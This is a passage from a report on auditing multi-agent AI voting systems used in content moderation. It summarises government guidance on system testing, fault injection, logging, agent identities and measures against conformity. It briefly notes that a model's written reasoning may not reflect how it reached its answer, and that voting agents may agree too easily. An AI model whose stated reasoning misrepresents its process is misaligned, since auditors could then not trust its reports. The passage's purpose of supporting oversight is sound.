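The other difficulty is that new kinds of cases can appear after testing. If one post in a hundred produces a discursive dilemma, a test on 500 posts will contain only about five, too few to show which votes the synthesiser follows or whether it is right to follow them. If users later invent a form of harassment that produces a dilemma in one post out of ten, the choice of rule will affect a tenth of the decisions about it. An auditor with stored profiles could see disagreement among the models growing before anyone had established the correct answers.

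### What current guidance asks for

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, advises organisations to test the whole system, because agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. It suggests starting in a closed environment with few agents and gradually making it more realistic, and injecting faults, such as corrupted outputs or a missing agent, to see whether the system recovers. The report presents these as options for an organisation to weigh against its own risks, not as requirements.

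Reid and colleagues recommend logging each agent's actions, messages and intermediate outputs, and giving every running copy of an agent its own identity. Without these identities, an auditor could not tell which of 41 runs of one model gave which answer. They also recommend that agents pass information in a fixed format instead of free text. A format with one field for each criterion would store the profile an auditor needs. They warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but an auditor can recompute a vote from the answers alone.

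Reid and colleagues give three reasons investigators may fail to find which agent caused an outcome. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. The discursive dilemma is a small example of the third case, in which Reid and colleagues argue that only the agents as a group can be the cause.

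Recommendations for agents that vote include using different models, hiding the other agents' answers during the first response, varying the order in which agents contribute, prompting for dissent and limiting how much of the discussion each agent sees. These measures are meant to keep agents from agreeing too easily. None of them checks whether the majority answers to connected questions are consistent, so a designer who adopts them all still needs a program that compares the committee's findings with the policy that links those findings.
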